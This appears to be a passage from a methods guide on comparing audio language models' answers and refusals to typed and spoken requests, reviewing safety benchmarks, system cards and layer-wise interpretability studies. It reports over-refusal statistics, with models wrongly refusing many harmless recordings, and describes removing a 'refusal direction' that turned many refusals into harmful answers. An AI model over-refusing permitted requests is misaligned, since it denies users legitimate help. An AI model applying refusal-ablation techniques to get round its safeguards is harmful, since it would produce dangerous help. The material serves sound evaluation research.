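In the example, the typed and spoken decisions agree on 180 of 200 requests, so p_o is 0.90. If the model made its typed and spoken decisions independently, at rates of 93% and 87%, they would agree on 0.93 × 0.87 + 0.07 × 0.13 = 0.818 of the requests. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.818)/(1 − 0.818), or about 0.45, which means that 90% agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

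Kappa can also mislead, because it falls as the refusal rates approach 100%. Suppose another model refuses 194 of the 200 requests in both forms, 2 only in text, 2 only in speech and 2 in neither. Only 2% of its pairs flip, but its kappa is 0.49, barely higher than in the example. A tester should publish all four counts so that readers can work out the rates, the flips and kappa.

Very high refusal rates limit how many pairs can flip. If a model refuses 98% of typed requests and 98% of spoken ones, at most 4% of the pairs can have flipped.

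### What counts as a refusal

A model can turn down a harmful request without saying no. Asked how to punish a cat for biting, it may explain that punishment doesn't work on cats and suggest something kinder. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore label each reply as a refusal, a harmless reply, a risky reply with warnings, or a harmful reply. They count a risky reply as unsafe even if it contains warnings. The percentages below are their averages over 14 categories of unsafe prompts, apparently for the spoken versions.

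| Model | Refusal | Harmless reply | Unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 50.0 | 39.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 46.2 | 41.9 | 11.4 |

Both models failed on about half of the prompts when only explicit refusals counted as successes, and on about a tenth when harmless replies counted too. The choice of measure matters most for controversial topics, where Phi-4 refused 10% of the prompts but gave unsafe replies to only 1%.

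*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of safety, fairness and privacy in English and Chinese, uses the broader definition, counting a reply as a refusal if it declines or redirects the user and contains no usable harmful detail. Under roughly that definition, Phi-4 would score about 90% in the table above and Qwen2-Audio about 88%. If a model refuses a typed request outright but gives harmless advice in response to the spoken version, that is a flip under the narrow definition but not under the broad one. The broad definition is better for measuring harm, and the narrow one is better for measuring whether the model treats both versions of the request the same way.

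Refusals need to be measured directly, because a model's answers about whether requests are unsafe can change between text and speech while its refusal rate barely moves. Wang and colleagues measured both. When asked, MiMo-Audio, an open model from Xiaomi, identified 12% of typed English requests as unsafe and 81% of the spoken versions, while its refusal rate stayed between 93% and 95%. Kimi-Audio's detection rate fell from 77% in text to 59% in speech, while its refusal rate fell by less than a percentage point. Because every request in this test was unsafe, a general tendency to answer yes would also raise the detection score.

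Mistakes in labelling the replies also create false flips. If a judge mislabels 5% of replies at random, and the model behaves identically in text and speech, 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the pairs will appear to flip, nearly as many as in the invented example. Aloufi and colleagues used an open language model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, as their judge. It matched a human annotator on only 68% of the safety labels in a sample of 50. The headline agreement of 85% also includes easier judgments about comprehension and tone. Some of the disagreements on safety labels may concern the line between a refusal and a harmless reply, which the broad definition ignores. People should read every flipped pair, without knowing which reply came from speech, and a sample of the pairs that did not flip.

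### Chance, mishearing and harmless look-alikes

As with accuracy, some flips happen by chance, and repeating the typed run gives an estimate of how many. Suppose that in the invented example, a second typed run flips 8 of the 200 requests, 4 in each direction. The 20 flips between text and speech are then well above what chance produces, and they split 16 to 4 instead of evenly. If the two typed runs had also differed on 20 requests, the overall flip rate would not be evidence that speech affects refusals, though a 16 to 4 split would still be suspicious.

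With greedy decoding, repeating a request usually gives the same reply, which makes the model look steadier than it is, so slightly rewording the request is a better control. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of randomness on three of their tests in which the sound of a recording calls for caution. With greedy decoding, the scores of Gemini-3-Pro and a reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni hardly varied over three runs. At the most random setting, their standard deviations were 4.3 and 5.4 points, so a gap of 5 points between single runs would be weak evidence of a real difference.

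Tests need to check separately for mishearing, because it can change whether a model refuses. If a model hears "bomb" as "balm" and explains how to make a balm from beeswax, its answer doesn't show that it would help make a bomb. The opposite mistake can make it refuse a harmless question about skin care.

Wang and colleagues transcribed every synthetic recording with Whisper and dropped those with a word error rate above 5%. This is strict for short requests. VoiceBench's harmful requests average 12 words, and a single wrong word in 12 is an error rate of 8%. The filter also affects speakers unequally, removing 6.8% of recordings in Indian English and 9.2% in African English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the varieties of Chinese. The remaining recordings are easier to interpret but probably understate the problems some speakers will have.

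Aloufi and colleagues instead checked comprehension from the reply. Their judge accepts any reply that relates to the intent of the request, including a refusal, and they score safety only on accepted replies. But "I can't help with that" fits almost any request, so the filter is likely to remove misunderstandings that led to an answer more often than those that led to a refusal, which would raise the measured refusal rate. A more direct check is to ask the model, in a separate run, to repeat the words in the recording. If its answer leaves out the words that make the request harmful, the tester should exclude both the spoken and typed versions, and report the gap with and without these pairs. The gap with all pairs included describes the product as people use it, since mishearing affects users whatever its cause.

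Testers also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) explains over-refusal with the example of a question about how to kill a Python process. XSTest, a text benchmark, contains many such questions, and a tester can have them read aloud. Test sets made this way are useful for measuring the speech-text gap because the typed and spoken versions form matched pairs, though *AOR-Bench* criticizes such sets for ignoring what is special about audio.

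Suppose a model refuses 87% of harmful requests when typed and 93% when spoken, and answers 95% of harmless requests when typed and 80% when spoken. The gaps, typed minus spoken, are −6 and +15 points. The model is more cautious with speech rather than better at recognizing harm, and the change is larger for harmless requests.

### Plain harmful requests

VoiceBench now has results for 40 systems on its 520 spoken harmful requests, and 24 of those systems refuse at least 96% of them. GPT-4o-Audio refuses 98.7%, and the cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o refuses 98.3%. Because most systems score so high, the test can reveal a collapse in refusals like LLaMA-Omni's but is not very useful for measuring small differences.

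A model can score high on refusals without much ability. SLAM-Omni, a small open model, refuses 94% of the harmful requests, but it answers only 4% of VoiceBench's factual questions correctly and does no better than guessing on multiple choice. It probably understood few of the requests it refused. Nemotron 3 VoiceChat, a full-duplex model from Nvidia, refuses 99.6% but scores 17% on following instructions. Without scores for typed versions of the same requests and for harmless requests that resemble them, these results show only that the models rarely gave harmful answers to these requests.

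OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early comparison between text and speech. OpenAI used its own synthesiser, Voice Engine, to read existing text safety tests aloud to GPT-4o, then scored the text of the replies. It found that refusals carried over well from text to audio. It also found no difference in safety behaviour between 27 English voices from many countries and three of its own system voices. OpenAI warned, however, that synthetic speech may not represent users' intonation, background noise or overlapping voices.

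In ChatGPT, a moderation classifier also checked transcripts of the user's speech and the model's replies, and blocked the output in certain severe categories. Someone testing through the app would therefore measure the model and the classifier together. To compare typed and spoken requests fairly, the tester would have to know whether both pass through the same filter.

Aloufi and colleagues report a less reassuring result for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal. They took 1,400 unsafe prompts from the text benchmark CoSafe, 100 in each of 14 categories, and had a synthesiser read them in a neutral female American voice. They summarize the comparison with two indices:

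- **Cross-Modal Safety Inconsistency (CMSI)** is the relative loss of safety performance when the input changes from text to audio. It was about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4.
- **Cross-Modal Toxicity Score (CMTS)** is the change in the toxicity of replies to the same prompts. A positive value means that replies to audio were more toxic.

The paper gives no formula for CMSI, so it is hard to tell how large a gap Qwen2-Audio's 31% represents. If CMSI is the drop in the refusal rate divided by the typed refusal rate, the model's 46.2% refusal rate in speech implies about 67% in text, a gap of 21 points. If it is the relative rise in unsafe replies, the 11.4% of unsafe replies in speech implies about 8.7% in text, a gap of less than 3 points. It cannot be a relative drop in the share of safe replies, because the typed share would then have to exceed 100%. The 31% also can't be assumed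 to be a gap in points or the share of pairs that flipped.

Phi-4's replies were more toxic after spoken prompts and Qwen2-Audio's after typed ones, though Aloufi and colleagues describe the differences as small. Toxicity scores measure offensive language, not dangerous help. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe replies to 21% of prompts about drug abuse, the highest share of any category, but its toxicity score there was only 0.2. On hate speech, it gave unsafe replies to 12% of prompts, with a toxicity score of 26.9. Toxicity can therefore change without any change in refusals.

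*VoxSafeBench* tests newer models on explicitly harmful requests from 20 categories. It presents the requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. The table shows the percentage of requests refused under the broad definition.

| Model | English: text | Clean speech | Varied speech | Chinese: text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
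| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | 97.3 | – | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 |

For the open models, speech changes the refusal rate by less than 2.5 points in either language. Gemini-3-Pro refuses spoken requests more often than typed ones, by 9.6 points on clean English recordings. Wang and colleagues describe this rise as a pattern in the Gemini models, but Gemini-3-Flash's refusals in Chinese fall by 1.0 point in clean speech and 4.4 points in varied speech.

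Gemini-3-Pro's higher refusal rate in speech may not be an improvement. The model may recognize harm better in speech, or it may be more cautious about everything it hears. Its replies to typed requests may also be longer, and so more likely to include a harmful detail, which the scoring counts as a failure. The test can't separate these explanations because all its requests are harmful. Harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones would test for caution, and the lengths of the replies are easy to compare.

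Wang and colleagues report overall rates for typed and spoken requests. They don't pair the two decisions on each request, but the rates set lower and upper limits on the share of decisions that changed. On clean English recordings, that share is between 0.2% and 3.8% for Qwen3-Omni and between 9.6% and 25.4% for Gemini-3-Pro.

The results of Aloufi and colleagues need not contradict these. Their models are older, and their ideal outcome for every prompt is a refusal, so a harmless reply may count against a model in their comparison but not in *VoxSafeBench*. The choice of requests also matters. Qwen2-Audio refused equally often in text and speech on VoiceBench, although Aloufi and colleagues found the same model inconsistent. VoiceBench's requests are openly harmful, whereas the CoSafe categories include controversial topics and misinformation, where it is often unclear whether a model should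 refuse. A gap is most likely to appear when the decision to refuse is close, so a test that contains only openly harmful requests will make refusals look more stable than they are.

None of these rates applies to people who deliberately try to get round the safeguards. Wang and colleagues found that such attempts make refusals much rarer in both text and speech.

### Comparing one voice model with another

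OpenAI's newest safety scores, in the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), have no typed baseline. They are for GPT-Live-1 and the model behind OpenAI's earlier Advanced Voice Mode, and run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. One set of prompts came from users who had agreed to share their recordings. OpenAI wrote the other from its safety policies and converted it to speech.

| Category | Users' prompts, old → new | Synthetic prompts, old → new |
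|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 |

The improvement on illicit behaviour is large on both sets. OpenAI says the fall in the emotional reliance score is not statistically significant. But the comparison is only between voice results, so it can't show whether GPT-Live-1 is as safe in speech as in text.

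The choice of prompts also favours the newer model. OpenAI built the users' set around cases the old voice models handled poorly. A new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but on different requests, would still do better on this set. OpenAI says the scores don't represent ordinary use, and they shouldn't be used to estimate how often either model gives an unsafe reply.

OpenAI says it transcribed the audio in the users' set and then generated the model's reply, so it is unclear whether the model received the recording or the transcript. The model received the synthetic prompts as audio. Both sets include delegation, so some of the improvement may come from the text model that does the harder work. OpenAI could measure the gap with its existing material by giving the transcripts to that text model and comparing the outcomes pair by pair. It would also need to test harmless requests,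 because a score for safe behaviour on difficult prompts doesn't show how often the model refuses ordinary ones.

### When the sound changes the right answer

All the comparisons so far assume that a request deserves the same reply whether it is typed or spoken, but *VoxSafeBench* also contains requests for which this isn't true. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home. The words themselves are harmless, so a model should answer the typed version. If it urges caution on the spoken version, the outcomes differ, but both responses are right.

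Wang and colleagues give these requests a better text baseline by writing the missing information into the prompt, for example "The speaker is a child". The table shows how often, in percent, a model mentioned the cue and then warned the user or declined. The table uses the version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before it answers.

| Cue | Gemini-3-Pro, heard | Gemini-3-Pro, written | Qwen3-Omni, heard | Qwen3-Omni, written |
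|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 39.5 | 85.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| Slurred speech | 76.1 | 92.0 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| Child in the background | 42.5 | 75.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 |
| Angry voice | 16.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |

Safety is lower in every row when the model has to hear the cue rather than read it. Often the model can recognize the cue but doesn't use it. When Wang and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Qwen3-Omni whether a speaker was a child or an adult, it was right 90% of the time, but it took the child's voice into account in only 0.5% of its replies to the actual requests. Anger is different because both models fell far short of the reply the researchers wanted even when the anger was written down.

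The absolute scores are low partly because the scoring is strict, giving no credit to a cautious reply that doesn't mention the child. However, a system prompt makes the test easier by reminding the model that the speaker's voice and the background may matter. Most of the recordings are synthetic. Using human recordings instead changed the average scores for anger, a child in the background and unsafe background audio by at most 3.2 points, but Wang and colleagues did not test a child's voice or slurred speech with human speakers.

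*AOR-Bench* covers the reverse case, in which the words sound harmful but the background sound makes them harmless. Yang and colleagues combined harmful-sounding speech with sounds from settings such as games, sports and emergencies. They made 500 recordings, ten for each of 50 scenes, and expanded them to 3,000 by varying the speaker's gender, emotion and speed. The 12 models they tested wrongly refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the original 500 recordings.

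These figures are not evidence of a speech-text gap, because a model should also refuse the same words typed without the background. In a sample of 50, annotators judged 92% of the speech harmful on its own and 95% of it harmless with the background. Adding a written description of the background lowered every model's average over-refusal. Much of the problem therefore lies in how the models use the sound.

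The benchmark does show how little refusals of harmful requests reveal about over-refusal. Yang and colleagues combine the two in a single score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful speech refused (TRR) and the share of harmless recordings not refused (1 − ORR):

MB = 2 × TRR × (1 − ORR) / (TRR + 1 − ORR)

Qwen2-Audio has an over-refusal rate of 17.8% and an MB score of 82.8%, which implies that it refused 83.4% of the harmful speech. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite has an over-refusal rate of 66.2% and an MB score of 48.0%, which implies that it refused 82.6%. The two models refused harmful speech almost equally often, but Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's refusal rate on recordings it should have answered was 48 percentage points higher.

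Instructions also strongly affected refusals. A system prompt that stressed safety raised the rate of wrongful refusals, in some cases to 100%. When Yang and colleagues asked three models to consider the whole scene before deciding, wrongful refusals fell by 23 to 26 points. If a typed and a spoken product use different system prompts, the gap between their refusal rates could therefore be larger than any in the comparison of plain requests above.

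### Which part of the model refusals depend on

If a model's spoken and typed refusals rely on the same internal mechanism, a tester can look for the point where speech fails to trigger it. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for that mechanism in five speech-native models. They measured how strongly a model leans towards refusing from the first token of its reply. Refusals tend to open with words such as "I'm" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with words such as "Sure" or "Here". With z for the score that the model gives each possible first token, the refusal margin is

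G = log Σ e^z (refusal openers) − log Σ e^z (compliance openers)

For harmful spoken requests, Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin was 6.85. At that margin, the refusal openers are together more than 900 times as probable as the compliance openers (e^6.85).

Foo and Lee then prepared 588 pairs of spoken prompts. Each pair had a harmful and a harmless prompt on the same subject, such as a request for malware and a question about how experts contain it. At each place they tested, they subtracted the model's average internal vector for harmless prompts from its average for harmful ones to get a direction along which the two kinds of prompt differ. They removed that direction from the model's vectors and measured how far the margin fell on categories of harm they had not used to find the direction.

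| Place in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Where speech enters the text model | −0.01 |
| Layer 8 of 28 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The refusal margin depends mostly on the middle and later layers of the text model, and the other four models showed the same broad pattern. But replacing the speech encoder's entire output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7, so information from the audio also contributes to the refusal, though not along the direction that Foo and Lee tested at the entrance to the text model.

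When Qwen2.5-Omni processed recordings, removing a direction found using only typed prompts had 99% of the effect of removing the direction found from speech. On typed prompts, removing the direction from speech had 73% of the effect of removing the one from typed prompts. Spoken and typed refusals therefore share much of their mechanism in this model, though not necessarily all of it.

The size of the effect depends on which harmless prompts are used. In the main experiment, the harmless prompts came from templates and the harmful ones were written naturally, so the direction may partly reflect prompt style. With natural harmless questions from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, but it was still far larger than at layer 8. Foo and Lee therefore claim only to have found where the margin depends on this direction, not where refusal is determined.

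A lower margin also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Removing the direction lowered the margins of all four models by similar amounts, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral (an open model from Mistral), 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5. Testers therefore still need to read the full replies to know whether refusals stay the same.

The margin is more useful for explaining flips that the tester has already found. When a model refuses a typed request but answers the spoken version, the tester can compare the two layer by layer. If the speech never moves the model's vectors far along the refusal direction, the text model probably did not detect that the request was one to refuse. If the speech does move them far and the model still answers, the fault is later in the processing. Foo and Lee left out LLaMA-Omni, an obvious model to examine this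 way, because it refused too few spoken requests.

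## Finding out what causes a measured gap

A wrong answer to a spoken request can come from a misheard word, a mistake in the reasoning or the way the model speaks its reply, and each needs a different fix. Some tests for the cause need only the recordings and a speech recogniser, so it makes sense to run them first. Others need access to the model's internal vectors, which makers of commercial systems rarely provide.

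A tester should first check that the score depends on the question. *Is Text All You Need?* describes such a check on VoiceBench's BIG-Bench Hard questions. One of its models got 57.9% right when it received each recording together with the written question, and still got about 55% when the audio was replaced. Always giving the most common answer in each category would have scored 53.7%. The model was only 4.2 points above that even with both the recording and the text, so speech could hardly lower its score.

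### Mishearing

The standard test for mishearing is a cascade control, in which a recogniser transcribes the recordings and the same model answers the transcripts as typed text. Hsu and colleagues ran this control on Qwen2.5-Omni in their layer-wise study and got these scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Typed | Spoken | Transcript from a recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, main comparison | 72.7 | 59.9 | 67.4 |
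| BIG-Bench Hard, shared instructions | 74.1 | 61.5 | 71.5 |
| SpeechMMLU | 73.5 | 70.2 | 59.2 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the cascade recovers 7.5 of the 12.8 points in the main comparison and 10.0 of the 12.6 points in the run with shared instructions. In the second run, the remaining 2.6 points could be due to chance (95% interval −0.1 to 5.4). The recordings therefore contained nearly everything the model needed, and most of the loss came from how Qwen2.5-Omni processes sound.

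On SpeechMMLU, the cascade scores 11 points lower than direct speech, even though the recogniser's average word error rate there was only 3.3%, lower than on BIG-Bench Hard. At least half of the 200 recordings that Hsu and colleagues checked had no word errors. If the model answered those transcripts as well as the typed originals, the cascade's 14.3-point loss from typed text would have to come from the other half, where a net 29% of the answers would have to change from right to wrong. A few wrong words per question are unlikely to change that many answers.

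The layout of the questions is a more plausible cause. A recogniser turns a question and its four options into running text, and the word error rate usually ignores punctuation and line breaks. Hsu and colleagues preserved or restored the option labels where they could, but they say that the control still combines the effect of transcription with the effect of a changed input format. A third version of each question would separate the two. It would have the original words, typed in the layout that a recogniser produces:

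typed − cascade = (typed − retyped) + (retyped − cascade)

The first bracket measures the loss from the layout, and the second measures the loss from wrong words. For example, if the retyped questions scored 62% on SpeechMMLU, the layout would account for 11.5 of the 14.3 points.

The control is also limited because Whisper may recognize a word that the speech-native model misses. A closer test of the model's speech recognition is to have it transcribe the recording and then answer its own transcript. In the multi-turn conversations described earlier, Muse-Spark regained most of its loss this way, so recognition errors were not the main cause. This test is still imperfect, since a model may recognize a word when transcribing but miss it when answering the recording directly.

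Counting repaired questions can also mislead. Of the 233 questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly from text but not from speech, the cascade repaired 181, or 78%. But playing the recordings at 1.2 times the speed repaired 113 of them without changing a word. Most of these questions have two possible answers, so almost any change to the input will turn some wrong answers into right ones. The tester needs to compare the repairs with those from a harmless change, such as faster playback, and to count the right answers that each change turns wrong.

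Testers can also make mishearing worse on purpose. Billa added background voices to the recordings, at levels up to the loudness of the speaker. A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 points, while the speech-native models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on judging sentiment and on commonsense questions. On sentiment, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind. A model that shows no sign of mishearing on clean synthetic recordings can therefore still have a serious problem in a noisy room.

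### Whether the model fails like a cascade

Billa's prediction that a speech-native model will make the same mistakes as a cascade applies only if both use the same text model. On commonsense questions in Billa's tests, Ultravox scored 70.5%, while a cascade with Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.3%. This gap of nearly 9 points mostly reflects the choice of text model rather than direct speech input, because Ultravox did not differ significantly from a cascade with Llama-3.1-8B, the text model Ultravox uses.

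Agreement on individual items gives more detail than the scores. Two cascades with the same text model but different sizes of Whisper agreed with a kappa of 0.93 to 0.98. Ultravox's kappa with its matched cascade was 0.93 on sorting news stories, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on sentiment, while Qwen2-Audio's with its own was only 0.54 to 0.85. Ultravox therefore comes close to behaving like a cascade on some tasks, but Qwen2-Audio does not.

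None of Billa's tasks requires several steps of reasoning, and a few keywords are often enough to recognise a news topic. The counts from Hsu and colleagues' run with shared instructions allow the same comparison on BIG-Bench Hard. Direct speech and the cascade were both right on 496 of the 1,000 questions and both wrong on 166. That is 66.2% agreement, compared with 54.9% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.25.

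This low kappa doesn't by itself show that Qwen2.5-Omni works quite differently from a cascade. The same calculation for the normal and faster recordings gives only 0.40, although the model and the words are identical in both. A low kappa on these puzzles therefore needs to be compared with the model's agreement with itself before anyone reads it as a difference in method. These two values compare right and wrong outcomes, while Billa's compare the answers themselves.

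### Losing track of who said what

Hsu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Omni does badly on BIG-Bench Hard's truth-telling puzzles ("web of lies") because it loses track of who said what. To test this in their entity-binding study, they prompted the model to list everyone mentioned, write down what each person says, work through the claims in order and then answer. The model makes the list without a transcript. The table gives scores in percent.

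| Model | Spoken, before → after | Typed, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.8 → 69.2 | 86.8 → 95.6 | 34.0 → 26.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 50.8 → 75.2 | 91.6 → 87.2 | 40.8 → 12.0 |

The prompt raised spoken accuracy by 16.4 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 24.4 points for Phi-4. The models could also write up to 1,024 tokens instead of 256, but the longer limit alone changed spoken accuracy over all four kinds of puzzle by no more than 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Omni still has a gap of more than 26 points, so Hsu and colleagues' description of the result as recovery to near the typed level is accurate for Phi-4 at most.

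A separate run on Qwen2.5-Omni, with a starting score of 51.6%, tested the parts of the prompt.

| Instruction | Spoken score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the required format | 55.6 | 4.0 |
| Required format and step-by-step reasoning | 59.2 | 7.6 |
| Required format and a list of the people | 62.0 | 10.4 |
| The whole prompt | 69.2 | 17.6 |

Listing the people helped more than reasoning step by step, which fits the diagnosis, though the difference was only seven puzzles out of 250. The generic instruction "Let us think step by step" raised the score by 2.4 points.

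Hsu and colleagues' main argument that the problem is specific to speech is weaker. They point out that the prompt helped speech more than text only on the puzzles. But typed accuracy was already so high that it could rise by at most 13.2 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 8.4 in Phi-4. On the navigation questions, which have no people to keep track of, a different structured prompt raised Qwen2.5-Omni's spoken score by 22.4 points, more than the list did on the puzzles. Written reasoning evidently helps this model with spoken questions in general.

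A simpler explanation for Phi-4 may be that the special prompt helped mainly by making the model reason at all. Without the prompt, 97% of its replies to the spoken puzzles were shorter than 30 characters, while it wrote out full reasoning for the typed ones. Hsu and colleagues tried the generic instruction only on Qwen2.5-Omni, so they can't rule this out for Phi-4. Comparing the lengths of replies to typed and spoken requests takes a few minutes and should come before any theory about lost names.

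Inconsistent mishearing is another possible cause. The earlier test, which replaced the typed names with random strings, doesn't rule it out, because each string must have stayed the same within a puzzle for the puzzle to be solvable. If a model hears "Ka" as "Cass" in one sentence and as "Kay" in the next, it loses the link between the two sentences. Changing typed names inconsistently, about as often as a recogniser gets them wrong, would show how much such errors matter. Running the cascade on just these puzzles would also help, because anyone could check its transcripts for inconsistent names.

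The study does show that the model had much of the ability to solve these puzzles and received the speech well enough to use it.

### Where typed and spoken requests diverge inside the model

With an open-weight model, a tester can compare the vectors for the spoken and typed versions of a question at each layer. The spoken version has many more vectors, and they may point in different directions from the typed ones, so the two sets can't be compared number by number. In the layer-wise study, Hsu and colleagues first matched the speech vectors to the words of the typed question, using the best alignment that keeps both in order. They then used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the patterns of similarity within each set of vectors.

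For one question at one layer, CKA starts with a table of how similar the vector for each word is to the vector for every other word. It needs one such table for speech, K, and one for text, L. After centring both tables, which removes what all the words have in common, the measure is

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator corrects for the tables' overall size. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. If the vectors for two names are close together and far from the vector for "lies" in both versions, CKA will be high, even if all the speech vectors point in quite different directions from the text vectors.

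In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, CKA similarity between speech and text representations was low in the early layers and rose in the middle ones. The rise was 0.09 to 0.13 larger than in a control with shuffled words. On SpeechMMLU, each speech layer resembled about six text layers almost equally well, so the layers do not correspond one to one. A second check, without word matching, tested whether each spoken question resembled its own typed version more than the typed versions of other questions. Only one of the four combinations of model and benchmark met all the criteria, so the evidence for alignment depends partly on the word matching.

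To examine what the middle layers contain, Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen2.5-Omni's vectors to tell which of 34 exam subjects a question belonged to. On the vectors entering the text model, the classifier was right 13% of the time for speech and 48% for text. By layer 10 it was right about 70% of the time for both, so by then the model has extracted the topic equally well from either version.

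The next measure tracks the answer instead of the question. Reading a layer's vector through the model's own output vocabulary gives a provisional probability for each possible answer. The answer margin is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one:

margin = p(correct) − max p(wrong)

If a layer gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2, and "yes" is correct, the margin is 0.6. If "no" is correct, it is −0.6.

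On the 233 BIG-Bench Hard questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly only from text, the text margin averaged 0.135 higher than the speech margin over the last six of the model's 28 layers. On the 107 questions it answered correctly only from speech, the speech margin was 0.230 higher. The two versions of a question can therefore look alike in the middle layers and still lead to different answers near the end.

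Hsu and colleagues grouped the questions by which version the model got right, so the direction of these differences is expected. The useful finding is where the margins separate, though the researchers don't claim to have found the cause. A second version of the margin, which uses probabilities over the whole vocabulary, also raises a doubt, because it showed the same pattern overall but almost none on the truth-telling puzzles, where the gap is largest.

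Making a model's speech vectors more similar to its text vectors doesn't by itself close the gap, and can make answers worse. Shifting and rescaling Qwen2.5-Omni's speech vectors to match the average and spread of its text vectors lowered accuracy on spoken questions from 62.3% to 46.8% when done at the input, and to 61.2% when done at the last layer. This adjustment is crude, so the result is little evidence of what training could achieve.

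Qwen2-Audio fails earlier. On SpeechMMLU, where its gap is 43 points, its CKA stayed at or below 0.07 in layers 10 to 21. The correct option's share of the probability reached 45% with text but, with speech, stayed near the 25% expected by chance. Hsu and colleagues call this pattern "representation failure" and the late divergence in Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o "decision instability". If the distinction holds, better alignment between speech and text could help Qwen2-Audio a good deal but would not fix the main problem in the other two.

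Finding either pattern in a model doesn't explain why the model developed it. Hsu and colleagues note that speech training data with less reasoning in it could produce the same results. Testing that would require training versions of one model on matched mixtures of data, because measurements on a finished model can't test it.

### Attention and the length of the input

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier positions in its input. Each attention head gives those positions weights that add up to 1. Just before the answer, the heads of Qwen2.5-Omni spread their weights more widely over spoken questions than over typed ones. In layers 23 to 28, it typically took 3.7 times as many positions to cover 90% of the weight. Some of this spread is unavoidable, because a spoken question fills six to eight times as many positions. The spread didn't distinguish right from wrong answers to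 spoken questions.

Hsu and colleagues therefore changed the attention without changing the recording or the number of positions. They raised each attention weight on the speech to the power 1/0.6 and rescaled the results to the same total. For example, weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become about 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13, so the largest weight grows and the others shrink. The model had to answer with the code X or Y. The researchers tried both ways of assigning the codes to the answers and both orders of stating the rules.

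Sharpening the attention in the late layers widened the difference between the scores of X and Y in all four set-ups, by 0.008 to 0.033. Sharpening it in the middle layers clearly widened the difference in only one set-up, and moving the sharpened weights to random positions within the speech did not clearly widen it in any. Spreading attention more widely over typed questions narrowed the difference in all four.

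This is causal evidence of a quite limited effect. A change of 0.033 multiplies the odds of choosing one code over the other by only 1.03. The measure also does not depend on which code is correct, so a model that became more decisive about wrong answers would get the same result. The researchers had planned to interpret the change as better answers only if the model gave the same answer under both assignments of the codes at least 75% of the time. With speech, it did so 73.7% and 59.9% of the time. They conclude that late attention affects how firmly the model chooses and make no claim about accuracy.

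If the length of the speech input causes the gap, shortening the input should narrow the gap. Hsu and colleagues sped up the recordings, cut out silences, or merged similar speech vectors inside the model until 56% of the input remained. The table gives the results on BIG-Bench Hard with shared instructions and includes the cascade for comparison.

| Change | Repaired, of the 233 right only from text | All wrong answers made right | All right answers made wrong | Net change in points |
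|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the speed | 113 | 151 | 129 | +2.2 |
| Silences removed | 104 | 139 | 126 | +1.3 |
| Speech vectors merged | 99 | 139 | 154 | −1.5 |
| Recogniser's transcript | 181 | 219 | 119 | +10.0 |

Each way of shortening the input fixed more than 40% of the failures, but it also made nearly as many correct answers wrong, or more. None of the three net changes is distinguishable from zero. With different instructions and a longer reply limit, speeding up the recordings fixed 61 of 178 failures and merging fixed only 26, so the ranking of the methods depends on the set-up. The results give little support to the theory that length is the main cause. They also don't support the opposite theory, that compression blurs the words, because merging did no clear net harm. However, the merging began only at layer 8, well after the encoder's own pooling.

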